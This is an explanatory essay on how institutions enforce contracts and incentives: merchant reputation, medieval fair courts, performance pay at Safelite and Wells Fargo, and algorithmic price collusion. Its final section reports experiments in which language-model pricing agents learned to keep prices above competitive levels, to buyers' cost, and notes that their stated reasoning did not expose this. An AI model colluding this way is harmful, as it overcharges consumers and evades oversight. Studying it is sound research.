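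*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the Maghribis controlled their agents through a "coalition". Members hired one another, shared news about how agents had behaved, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a fellow member.

Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing had reason to join such a boycott, though the cheat might be the best agent available, because a known cheat must be paid more to stay honest. Suppose an agent can steal 30 and has a *d* of 0.9. An agent with a good name can always find another employer, so a wage of 3 a season is worth 30 over time and is just enough to prevent theft. A known cheat has only the present job. If that job has a one-in-five chance of ending each season for some unrelated reason, the wage must be 8.4 to make the job worth 30. Each merchant therefore saves money by hiring someone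 else, even if the cheat is no more dishonest by nature than other agents. This works only while merchants expect one another to shun cheats. If they all expected forgiveness, the cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent and would cost no more to hire.

Some cases in the letters fit this pattern. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) describes Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Merchants outside the quarrel stopped dealing with him, and he complained that nobody would go into business with him. He later cleared his name but still had trouble finding partners. In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and people who owed the agent money withheld payment.

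The second case suggests that an agent with capital of his own might be easier to trust because other traders could withhold it. Greif found that 71% of the Maghribis who appeared repeatedly in his records worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% of traders in twelfth-century Genoa. He thinks merchants in Genoa relied more on courts and on their own dealings with each agent.

### Courts in the same letters

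In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) re-examined the published letters and concluded that no such coalition had existed. They found that merchants registered partnerships in court, sued over debts before Jewish and Muslim judges, and took one dispute to the sultan. In some cases the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Maghribis also formed partnerships with Muslims, who had little to fear from a boycott among Maghribis.

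Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also knew that rumours could be false. Khalluf ben Musa told a partner that he would never have joined him "had I listened to what people say".

Greif replied that most of these lawsuits had nothing to do with overseas agents. He counted at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents in all the sources his critics cited. In the main collection of 745 documents, at most six court papers might concern such disputes, whereas 13 cases dealt with the estates of agents who had died abroad. Since a merchant could hire agents many times during his life, disputes with agents should have been far more common than estate cases if courts had been the usual remedy. Greif also counted between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners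 and agents. Under his theory, merchants would hire a few such outsiders, when the extra profit justified the extra risk.

The courts' powers are better evidence on this question than the number of lawsuits. As Greif acknowledges, a court may hear few cases because it is useless or because it is so effective that nobody dares to cheat. According to Greif, the Jewish court awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments and struggled to reach anyone who had moved away. One merchant in Alexandria waited about ten years to pursue a partner who sent him neither accounts nor money, and acted only after hearing that the man was in Fustat.

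Later legal history can support either side. Courts could demand an oath from partners, and the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides extended it to agents, which gave Jewish courts a way to enforce these arrangements. Greif infers that merchants had not relied on courts for this before. But Mosaic's *Did Maimonides Reform Jewish Law to Keep Jews Out of Islamic Courts?* (2018) reports the historian Mark Cohen's view that the lack of this remedy had driven Jewish traders to Muslim judges, and that Maimonides wanted to stop them.

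The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Greif accepts that courts recorded agreements and made misconduct public, which helped reputation work. By 2012, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that traders used reputation to put pressure on one another, and argued that the surviving documents could not show how much courts had mattered relative to reputation. The letters seem to support Greif on how merchants disciplined their agents, but they do not show that reputation would have been enough without the courts.

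### A judge with records but no police

Gossip works less well as a community grows, because no merchant can follow everyone's dealings. Milgrom and colleagues asked whether a judge who could not seize property or jail anyone might make up for this by keeping records. In their model, merchants never meet the same partner twice, and each deal has five steps.

1. Each merchant may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
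2. They trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A victim may bring a complaint, at some cost, but only after having paid for the check in step 1.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge keeps a permanent record of any refusal.

Merchants refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. In one of the model's examples, with every amount multiplied by ten, an honest deal earns 10 and cheating earns 30, as before. The check costs 5 and a complaint costs 10. Damages cost the cheat 20, but the victim receives only 10 because half is lost in turning the cheat's assets into payment.

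Cheating and then paying damages earns 30 − 20 = 10, no more than an honest deal. The victim receives 10 for a complaint that costs 10, so complaining is just worthwhile. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 20 but loses all future trade, which is worth 5 a deal after the fee. Those future deals are worth 20 in total when *d* is 0.8, so a cheat who is at least that patient will pay. If damages were larger, a cheat with *d* at exactly 0.8 would leave the market rather than pay, and if they were smaller, cheating would be more profitable than dealing honestly.

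The fee halves the profit from every future deal, which raises the necessary *d* from 2/3 to 4/5. Merchants pay it because anyone who skips the check loses the right to complain, which gives the other side a reason to cheat. Each merchant pays to protect a single deal, but their checks together keep known cheats out of the market. Since nobody cheats in this equilibrium, there are no complaints or damages to pay for, and the fee is the only running expense.

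The judge is also self-interested, and could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader who refuses to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the trader may do better to refuse. In the equilibrium they describe, a trader who pays once can expect the judge to demand all their future profits, so they might as well cheat on the current deal, which brings 30 minus the fee of 5 and the bribe. A trader who refuses loses the current deal but keeps later ones, worth 5 each. With these figures, refusing is sure to be better only if *d* is at least 5/6, so traders must be even more patient when the judge might extort them. When traders refuse, the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee, and so has no reason to make the threat.

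Bribes from real cheats are harder to prevent. If the judge hid a trader's unpaid judgment, the trader could earn 25 from another dishonest deal and share it with the judge. Milgrom and colleagues considered this the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and their model doesn't solve the problem.

### Who ran the Champagne fairs

The model's main historical inspiration was the six fairs held each year in the French county of Champagne, where Italian and Flemish merchants exchanged spices for cloth in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Milgrom and colleagues described private judges there who applied the merchants' own code, known as the law merchant, without a state to enforce it.

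*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1170s they had appointed wardens for the fairs. By the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison debtors. Town and church courts competed with them for cases, and foreign merchants chose to use these courts. One priory's court had jurisdiction over the autumn fair in Provins for only a week, and was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last day. Legal historians have found no merchant code that all of medieval Europe accepted.

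Public courts still had to deal with debtors who had gone home. After about 1260, the wardens could write to the authorities where a debtor lived and ask them to enforce payment. After at least three letters had failed, they could threaten to ban every merchant under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299 they asked London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres. The mayor decided that the Florentine owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London, not those of Florence. London still put the wardens off for seven years.

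The logic of the 1990 model still holds, since it shows what a record-keeper without police could achieve. The paper describes the model as stylised and mentions that a local lord might appoint the judges. But the fairs are no longer good evidence that long-distance trade flourished without public enforcement. Exclusion was still the main threat against merchants beyond the courts' reach, and in Champagne officials made that threat.

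### Contracts, ratings and courts today

Firms with access to good courts often behave much as the Maghribis did. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, based on interviews with businesspeople and lawyers in Wisconsin. Firms planned large or unusual deals carefully, but in routine sales the buyer and seller often went ahead after exchanging printed forms with conflicting terms. A packaging manufacturer checked its orders from four years and found that between 60% and 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract. When something went wrong, managers usually telephoned each other and avoided quoting clauses, because they wanted to do business again. Lawsuits mostly came after the relationship had ended. These firms could still sue as a last resort, so the interviews can't show how they would have behaved without courts.

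Online buyers and sellers also have to trade with strangers. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used the established name. The seller and the type of goods were the same, so the difference was probably due to his record under that name.

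A seller who cheats and starts again under a new name gives up this premium until the new name has a good record. That loss may deter small thefts but not large ones. In a second test, Resnick and colleagues found that one or two complaints did not hurt new sellers. Buyers may already have been wary of newcomers or not have looked closely at the complaints. A bad record is a weak punishment if a cheat can easily take a new name, which is one reason for proposals to give AI agents lasting identities.

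Faster courts can give borrowers more reason to repay. A 1993 law in India created special tribunals where banks could recover debts of at least one million rupees, and these opened in different states at different times. Sujata Visaria used a large bank's records to compare loans above and below the threshold, before and after the tribunals arrived. In 2009 she reported that the tribunals had reduced late repayment by 28%, and that the bank had passed on some of the benefit by lowering interest rates on new loans by one to two percentage points.

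In 2012 Visaria, Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal and Dilip Mookherjee found that the tribunals had shifted credit from small borrowers to large ones. If the supply of credit is limited and stronger enforcement makes wealthy borrowers' promises to repay more credible, they can borrow more, which leaves less for others.

### When the enforcer breaks the rules

A court with the power to seize a debtor's goods can abuse it by seizing an honest merchant's. This is a version of the question in the title of Hurwicz's Nobel lecture: who will guard the guardians? For over a century, the counts of Champagne protected visiting merchants largely out of self-interest, because the fairs brought them large revenues. When a French nobleman robbed moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, the count demanded compensation and wrote that such an injury threatened "the ruin of my fairs". The towns relied on court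 fees for regular income, which gave their judges a reason to attract foreign merchants.

Champagne came under the French crown in 1285, and King Philip IV had other priorities. In 1291 he arrested Italian merchants and released them only when they agreed to pay large sums. On 2 January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the royal treasury. Edwards and Ogilvie give the tax revenue from the other five fairs:

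| Year | Revenue (livres tournois) |
|---|---|
| About 1275 | 5,800 |
| 1296 | 8,383 |
| 1298–99 | 3,320 |
| About 1310 | 1,760 |

New taxes may account for part of the peak in 1296, and the war kept Flemish merchants away. But revenue soon fell well below its level of the 1270s, and Edwards and Ogilvie attribute the initial collapse to royal policy. The calculation about a merchant's good name offers one explanation for that policy. The counts could expect to collect from the fairs for decades, while a king who needed money for a war may have valued next year's revenue at much less than two thirds of this year's.

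The merchants could punish a ruler only by leaving, and a ruler lost little when one merchant left. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds helped to solve this problem by organising boycotts that individual traders would otherwise have been tempted to break. In 1262 Flemish merchants together boycotted the fairs after a customs collector on the road to Champagne mistreated them. The threat of losing the merchants' trade did not stop Philip. From about 1315 the crown repeatedly ordered the revival of the fairs but kept its restrictions on wool exports, and the Italians bought their wool in Flanders and England instead. The last important group of Italian merchants left the fairs in 1350.

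## Pay inside firms: Safelite Glass and Wells Fargo

Managers often can't see how hard their employees are working, just as a merchant in Fustat couldn't see what his agent in Palermo was doing. Courts are little help, because a judge can check whether someone did a job but not whether they tried hard. Many firms therefore pay for results. This worked well at Safelite Glass, an American company that replaces car windows, but did serious harm at the bank Wells Fargo.

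### Hidden effort and luck

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal (here, a firm) hires an agent (a worker) whose effort it can't observe. The firm can observe output, but output depends partly on luck. A salesperson may work hard and still sell little in a year when demand is low. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016) compares the problem to car insurance. Full cover would protect drivers from bad luck but give them less reason to be careful, so insurers make them pay part of each claim. A fixed salary is like full cover, and pay for results is like making the driver share the cost.

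Suppose effort *e* adds *e* to output on average and costs the worker *e*²/2 in tiredness and lost leisure, measured in money. The firm pays a fixed salary plus a share *b* of output. A small increase in effort raises the worker's pay by *b* per unit and the worker's cost by *e* per unit, so the worker chooses *e* = *b*. The total gain from this effort is *b* − *b*²/2, which is largest when *b* = 1. The worker then keeps all the output, as a taxi driver does after renting a cab for a fixed fee.

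However, a larger share also makes the worker's pay depend more on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want a higher salary to accept that. In the standard version of the model, the extra salary is *Rb*²/2, where *R* is higher when output depends more on luck or the worker dislikes risk more. The best share is 1/(1 + *R*).

| Cost of risk (*R*) | Best share for the worker | Total gain at that share | Total gain if the worker keeps everything |
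|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.1 | −1.5 |

A firm can use stronger incentives if it removes some of the luck from its measure of performance. An oil company's share price rises and falls with the price of oil, which its chief executive doesn't control. In 1979, the Finnish economist Bengt Holmström proposed basing the executive's pay on how the company's share price compares with those of its competitors, according to Social Science Space.

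### Safelite's piece rates

In the early 1990s Safelite built a computer system to coordinate customers' calls, stock and appointments. It also recorded how many windows each installer fitted. Hall, Lazear and Madigan (2000) report in *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* that the average was only 2.5 a day, although fitting a windscreen generally took less than an hour. The warehouse was partly responsible, because it gave installers the wrong part between 10% and 20% of the time. But installers also earned the same hourly wage however many windows they fitted, and some made little effort.

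During 1994 and 1995, Safelite began paying its installers a piece rate, which averaged about $20 for each window fitted. It also guaranteed them about $11 an hour, close to their old wage. Over an eight-hour day, the guarantee equaled the piece-rate pay for 4.4 windows, leaving aside payments for other work such as repairs. Many installers ended up relying on the guarantee, but they still had reasons to work faster. Safelite originally planned to cut it by about 30% after twelve weeks, and managers may have become less patient with installers who kept needing it.

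Edward Lazear, an economist at Stanford, obtained monthly records for 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company introduced the new pay gradually, he could compare installers on piece rates with others still on hourly pay, and could often compare the same person under both. In *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), he found that output per worker rose by 44%, after allowing for differences between months and years. When he compared each installer only with their own earlier record, the rise was about 22%, so roughly half the gain came from the same people producing more.

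Most of the rest probably came from changes in who worked there. Fast installers could now earn more than slow ones, so they had more reason to join and to stay. Lazear's 1996 draft of *Performance Pay and Productivity* shows that departures rose overall after the change but not among the most productive installers. Installers hired under piece rates fitted only about 5% fewer windows than those hired earlier, even though experience made installers much faster. The order in which the company switched its regions to piece rates may also explain some of the gain.

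A given installer's pay rose by about 10%, while the average labour cost of fitting a window fell from about $44 to $35. Profits rose too. The effect on output grew during an installer's first year on piece rates, so it was not just a response to novelty. However, some of this growth may reflect slower installers leaving.

Safelite did not assign the new pay at random, and its new managers were changing other things at the time, so Lazear could not fully separate the effect of pay from the effects of those changes. In *Personnel Economics* (2007), Lazear and Shaw cite an experiment with random assignment that gave a similar result. Bruce Shearer studied a tree-planting firm and found that workers planted about 20% more when they were paid by the tree. Only nine planters took part, but each worked under both pay systems.

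An installer paid by the window might rush. Safelite had two ways of dealing with this. Both relied on bad work showing up quickly, usually as a broken windscreen, and on knowing who had done it. In one, the installer had to buy new glass and fit it without pay before taking any more paid jobs. In the other, the company gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen installer from the same shop. Everyone in the shop knew whose mistake it was, and colleagues pressed those who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

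### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo also paid and judged its staff by something it could count. From 1998 its retail business, the Community Bank, increasingly relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. The bank called this "the foundation of our business model", according to the facts it later admitted to the US Department of Justice. Its slogan was "Eight is great", meaning eight products for every household. Branch staff could earn bonuses for meeting sales targets and risked dismissal for missing them.

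Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of Wells Fargo employees provided millions of accounts and products without customers' consent or under false pretences, as BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo to pay $3 billion for illicit sales conduct* (2020) reports. They forged signatures, invented email addresses, and moved customers' money into new accounts to make those accounts look active. In 2017, outside reviewers working for the bank estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts opened since 2009 might have been unauthorised. This is an upper estimate because the reviewers identified suspicious accounts mainly by how little customers had used them.

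The accounts brought the bank very little money. An earlier review had found about 2.1 million suspicious accounts, which produced about $2.4 million in fees, or just over a dollar each. Staff were meeting the target without doing what it was meant to encourage. But the sales figures impressed investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, later charged the bank with misleading them about the success of cross-selling.

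The targets were too high for many branches to meet honestly. An investigation for the bank's independent directors in 2017 found that some managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to succeed. The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* quotes an employee who told senior executives in 2010 that staff would be "terminated" if they missed their goals. Employees who expect to be fired for missing a target may fake sales, since they will be fired for faking only if they are caught.

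Tens of thousands of Wells Fargo employees faced allegations of unethical sales practices between 2011 and 2015, and the bank dismissed more than 5,300. It kept its sales targets until late 2016. Leaders of the Community Bank division had known about the misconduct for years, but their superiors and investors judged them by the sales figures too. This is Hurwicz's problem of guarding the guardians, because the supervisors benefited when the people they supervised cheated.

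In September 2016 two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed $185 million in penalties on Wells Fargo. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bank admitted to identity theft and to creating false records, under an agreement that postponed prosecution for three years. The former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the Community Bank, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

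The $3 billion was about two months' profit for Wells Fargo, which had earned $19.5 billion in 2019. In 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had barred the bank from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets. ICBA's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) reports that the bank also had to improve its governance and replace three directors. Unlike a fine, the growth limit cost Wells Fargo more the longer it took to reform. Its rival JPMorgan Chase grew by more than half from 2018 to 2025.

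The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the growth limit on 3 June 2025, after a third-party review of Wells Fargo's improvements, but left other parts of the 2018 order in force. Fed governor Michael Barr credited the bank's managers and board as well as "strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). Because all of these changed together, we can't tell from this case how much the growth limit achieved by itself.

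### When only part of the job is measured

The basic model has trouble explaining both cases. Its only reason for weak incentives is that output depends partly on luck, so firms that can measure output well should usually pay for it, yet many pay fixed wages. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) offered another reason in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*: most jobs involve several tasks, and rewarding one affects how much attention workers give the others.

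Suppose a banker can work up to 40 hours a week, split between selling accounts and helping existing customers. The bank can count sales but can't measure help. Spending *h* hours on either task is worth 80*h* − *h*² dollars to the bank, so each extra hour on the same task adds less than the one before. On a fixed salary, the banker is willing to work 30 hours and divides them evenly between the two tasks. A bonus for sales persuades the banker to work all 40 hours, but the banker now gives up bonus pay for every hour spent helping customers.

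| Pay | Hours selling | Hours helping | Value of selling | Value of helping | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 15 | 15 | $975 | $975 | $1,950 |
| Bonus for sales | 40 | 0 | $1,600 | $0 | $1,600 |
| Equal reward for both | 20 | 20 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 |

With the bonus, the banker works a third more hours and the value of sales rises by 64%, but the total value of the banker's work falls by 18%. A manager who sees only the sales figures would think the bonus was a success. The last row shows the best result, but the bank can't reach it with bonuses because it has no measure of help.

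The example assumes the banker will do some useful work for a salary. If the banker did nothing without a bonus, even 40 hours of selling would be an improvement. When workers are willing to do some work for a salary, Holmström and Milgrom's model can explain why a firm might pay a fixed wage even though it can measure some of the work well. Another solution is to split the job. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of one teacher who earns bonuses for mathematics scores while another receives a salary for mentoring.

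At Wells Fargo, staff could also raise the number of accounts without selling anything. Suppose an honest sale takes two hours and a fake one takes ten minutes. A banker with a weekly target of 30 sales would need 60 hours to meet it honestly, but less than 42 hours with 20 real sales and ten fake ones. A higher target increases the pressure to cheat without making honest selling faster.

Safelite's measure was harder to fake than Wells Fargo's. Customers phoned the company, which assigned each job, so an installer could not invent a customer. The obvious risk was that installers would neglect quality, but bad work soon became visible and the installer often had to pay for it. At Wells Fargo the harm fell mostly on customers, many of whom didn't know about the accounts, and later on shareholders. These differences can explain the results even if the installers were no more honest than the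 bankers.

Evidence from manufacturing also supports the several-tasks model. Lazear and Shaw describe a study by Richard Freeman and Morris Kleiner of a firm that dropped piece rates. Productivity fell, but profits rose because piece rates had interfered with other goals, such as keeping less stock. In *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, Susan Helper, Kleiner and Yingchun Wang found that after factories replaced piece rates with hourly pay or a share of the group's gains, workers did worse on easily observed tasks but better on those that were hard to observe. Profits also rose. Promotions can have a similar effect to bonuses. In a study of Australian firms, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found that workers with more to gain from promotion were absent less but also less cooperative.

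### Teams that share their whole output

Safelite could tell who had fitted each window, but in many jobs the firm sees only what a group produces, so one member can rely on the others' work. Suppose four partners share their output equally. As before, effort *e* adds *e* to output and costs *e*²/2, so the efficient level is 1 for each partner. But each partner keeps only a quarter of any extra output they produce, and so chooses an effort of 1/4. The total gain is 0.875 instead of 2.

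Unequal shares don't solve this. Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that when nobody can observe individual effort, no rule that divides all of a team's output among its members can make efficient effort a Nash equilibrium. Each partner would have to lose a full unit whenever their own laziness reduced output by a unit. Since nobody can tell which partner was lazy, all four would have to lose a unit each. But output has fallen by only one unit, so the other three units would have to go to someone outside the team.

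An outside owner can promise each partner 1 if total output reaches 4, and keep everything if it doesn't. If the others work, a partner who also works receives 1 for effort that costs 0.5, while one who slacks gets nothing. The Clarke-Groves rule for public goods similarly does without a balanced budget. Holmström concluded that firms with an outside owner have an advantage over partnerships.

The owner's contract also has weaknesses. If the others do nothing, reaching the target alone would take one partner more effort than the pay is worth, so everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The owner profits when the team just misses the target, so he or she might bribe a partner to slack. If luck affects output, the whole team can lose its pay through no fault of its own.

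Rasmusen (1987) showed an exception to the theorem, in which a team may not need an outsider if its members dislike risk enough. When output falls short, the team picks a member at random, takes that member's pay and divides it among the others. The money stays in the team, but everyone fears being picked. The rule can make people work without anyone knowing who was lazy, though it would often punish the wrong person.

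Many members of real partnerships work harder than the simple model predicts. They can watch one another and may care what their colleagues think, as Safelite's installers did when someone caused too many repairs.

### When a fine increases lateness

A financial incentive can also weaken this kind of good will. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published the best-known example, *A Fine Is a Price*, in 2000. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. They recorded how often this happened for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

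Late arrivals in the six centres with the fine rose over several weeks to about twice the earlier level, although a standard model predicts less lateness when being late costs more. Lateness did not rise similarly in the other four centres. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study.

Before the fine, parents may have felt that being late took advantage of the teacher's kindness. Once it was introduced, they may have felt that they were paying for extra care, and removing the fine didn't bring back the earlier feeling. Gneezy and Rustichini also proposed an explanation that doesn't require parents' feelings to have changed. The parents' agreement with the centre was an incomplete contract, meaning that it didn't specify what would happen in every situation that mattered. Before the fine, parents may have worried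 that repeated lateness would lead to a worse penalty. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

It also tested only a small fine, and a much larger one would probably have reduced lateness. In a separate experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini had Israeli school students collect donations for charity. Students promised 1% of what they raised, paid by the researchers, collected about a third less than students promised nothing. Those promised 10% collected more than the 1% group but slightly less than the unpaid group. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found in 2008 that offering Swedish women a small payment almost halved the share willing to become blood donors. The effect disappeared when the women could give the money to charity, and the payment had no significant effect on men.

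Lazear wrote in his 1996 draft that the Safelite data refuted the claim that paying for results may reduce output. They do refute it for Safelite, where installers already worked for money and the new system paid them more for doing more. The parents in Haifa had no such arrangement with the teachers, and their manners had been limiting lateness at no cost to the centre. A designer who assumes that people respond only to money can overlook such a restraint and destroy it. The parents could still be self-interested in mechanism design's sense, since an agent's aims can include being considerate. A rule may change what people think an action means as well as its price.

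Good will doesn't always last either. In *Anatomy of a Contract Change*, Rajshri Jayaraman, Debraj Ray and Francis de Véricourt studied tea pluckers on an Indian plantation whose basic wage rose while their piece rates stayed the same or fell. The standard model predicts they would pick no more tea than before, but in the first month output rose by 20% to 80%. Closer supervision explained only part of this, and gratitude for the higher wage may explain some of the rest. Within a few months the whole increase had disappeared.

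## Pricing algorithms: when market rules fail to stop collusion

Competition keeps prices down because any seller can win customers by charging less than the others. Buyers lose that protection if the sellers collude, which means acting together, by agreement or by learned habit, at the expense of others. Some bidders in spectrum auctions colluded by sending messages in the last digits of their bids. Pricing software may be able to collude without sending any message, which is a problem for laws that forbid only agreements.

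### What two sellers gain by colluding

Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 10 a unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If one seller produces *q*, the other earns most by producing half of 90 − *q*. In the Nash equilibrium, both do this and each produces 30, for a total of 60. But their combined profit is highest when they produce a total of 45. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

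| | Output of each | Price | Profit of each | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 | 1,800 |
| Both collude | 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| One cheats the other | 33.75 and 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 and 759 | 1,582 |

Collusion brings the sellers 225 more between them and costs buyers 787.5, so it is also inefficient.

In a single round, each seller would do better to cheat. If the sellers meet every round, a cheater earns an extra 127 once but loses 112.5 in every later round if the other seller responds by competing permanently. Colluding is therefore better for a seller who values next round's income at least 53% as much as this round's. The same incentive kept medieval merchants honest, but here it sustains collusion at customers' expense.

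A regulator can remove the gain from collusion by setting an expected penalty above 112.5 per seller per round. If it catches only one collusive round in ten, the fine must exceed 1,125, which is more than a seller's profit for the round.

### How software learns to punish a price cut

In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which pricing programs learned to collude by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table of estimates of how much every possible price would earn in the long run, given the prices both sellers had charged in the last round. It then repeated three steps.

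1. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried one at random.
2. It observed its profit.
3. It moved its estimate for that price towards this profit plus the discounted value of the best price available in the next round.

Because of the last step, a program can learn that price cuts lead to retaliation. Suppose both programs are charging a high price and one lowers its price, which raises its profit in that round. If the rival then lowers its price too, the first program earns less than usual over the next few rounds, and these results gradually reduce its estimate of what a price cut is worth. It ends up avoiding price cuts, even though no threat was made. The rival retaliates because, after a cut, a low price has a higher estimated value in its own table than a high price.

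A short punishment can deter cheating. In the example above, a seller who values next round's income at 0.9 of this round's gains 127 by cheating. One round of renewed competition costs the seller 101, which is less than the gain, but two rounds cost 192.

The programs Calvano and his colleagues studied typically gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

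The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than most shops could devote to experiments. Later work found that the result depends on how much the programs experiment, how the market works and whether the sellers use the same program. In 2023 Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that some apparent collusion arises because programs stop experimenting too early to find that a lower price would earn more. More experimentation could fix that problem, but buyers pay too much whether the collusion is real or only apparent.

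### German petrol stations

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

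Their 2024 study found that stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In an early draft, that rise was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station understand its customers, since a station without competitors would have benefited too. The delay suggests the programs needed time to learn.

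The evidence is still indirect. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, and some may have adopted it because they expected margins to rise. The researchers tried to account for this by using the adoption rate across each station's brand, which depended partly on decisions at headquarters. They could not inspect the software, so they could not check whether it punished price cuts.

### Language models as sellers

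Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't need such long training in the market where they will work. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as a reason for the first experiments with them, and adds that competitors might exploit a Q-learning program while it was learning. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in their instructions affected how high prices went, even though no version told them to collude. Their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

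Newer results depend heavily on how the seller sets up the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. A tiny price cut wins all the customers, so collusion is especially tempting to break. They first ran seven older kinds of learning program against one another in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million rounds, prices were close to cost in 25 of the pairings.

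Language models could keep prices high even in this market. Two copies of the same agent did so when each read the full record of both sellers' prices and chose one price each round. But agents moved towards the competitive price when they received only a summary and chose the odds of charging various prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes kept returning to a very high price while the other charged slightly less and took most of the sales. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without settling at a fixed level.

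A regulator therefore can't judge a pricing agent by its model and instructions alone, and reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most was accurate about its intention to cooperate. Another model, whose stated reasoning best matched how it reached its prices, also charged more than the competitive level.

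These results may not carry over to real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real sellers use different models, write their own instructions, hold different data and update their prices at different times. Any of these differences could make it harder for agents to settle on a high price or recognise a punishment. The German study shows that an effect can occur outside the laboratory, but it concerns older software.

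### What the law can reach

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A seller who watches a rival's prices and decides independently to match them hasn't broken it. If two sellers use separate pricing programs that each learn to punish price cuts, they may charge as much as a cartel without agreeing on anything.

The law can't simply ban firms from responding to each other's prices, because competition consists largely of such responses. A price cut meant to punish a rival can look just like one meant to win its customers. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning certain pricing programs and identifying them by testing how they react when a rival changes its price. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would have to cover how a seller connects the program to the market.

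Collusion cases are easier to bring when competitors share software. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, the Justice Department argues that landlords who used this software entered into an agreement. They signed licences under which they gave RealPage confidential daily data on rents and renewals, and its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The department also alleges that by adopting the software, landlords agreed with RealPage to align their prices and understood that this was the likely effect. On this argument, the licences provide the agreement that two sellers with separate programs would lack.

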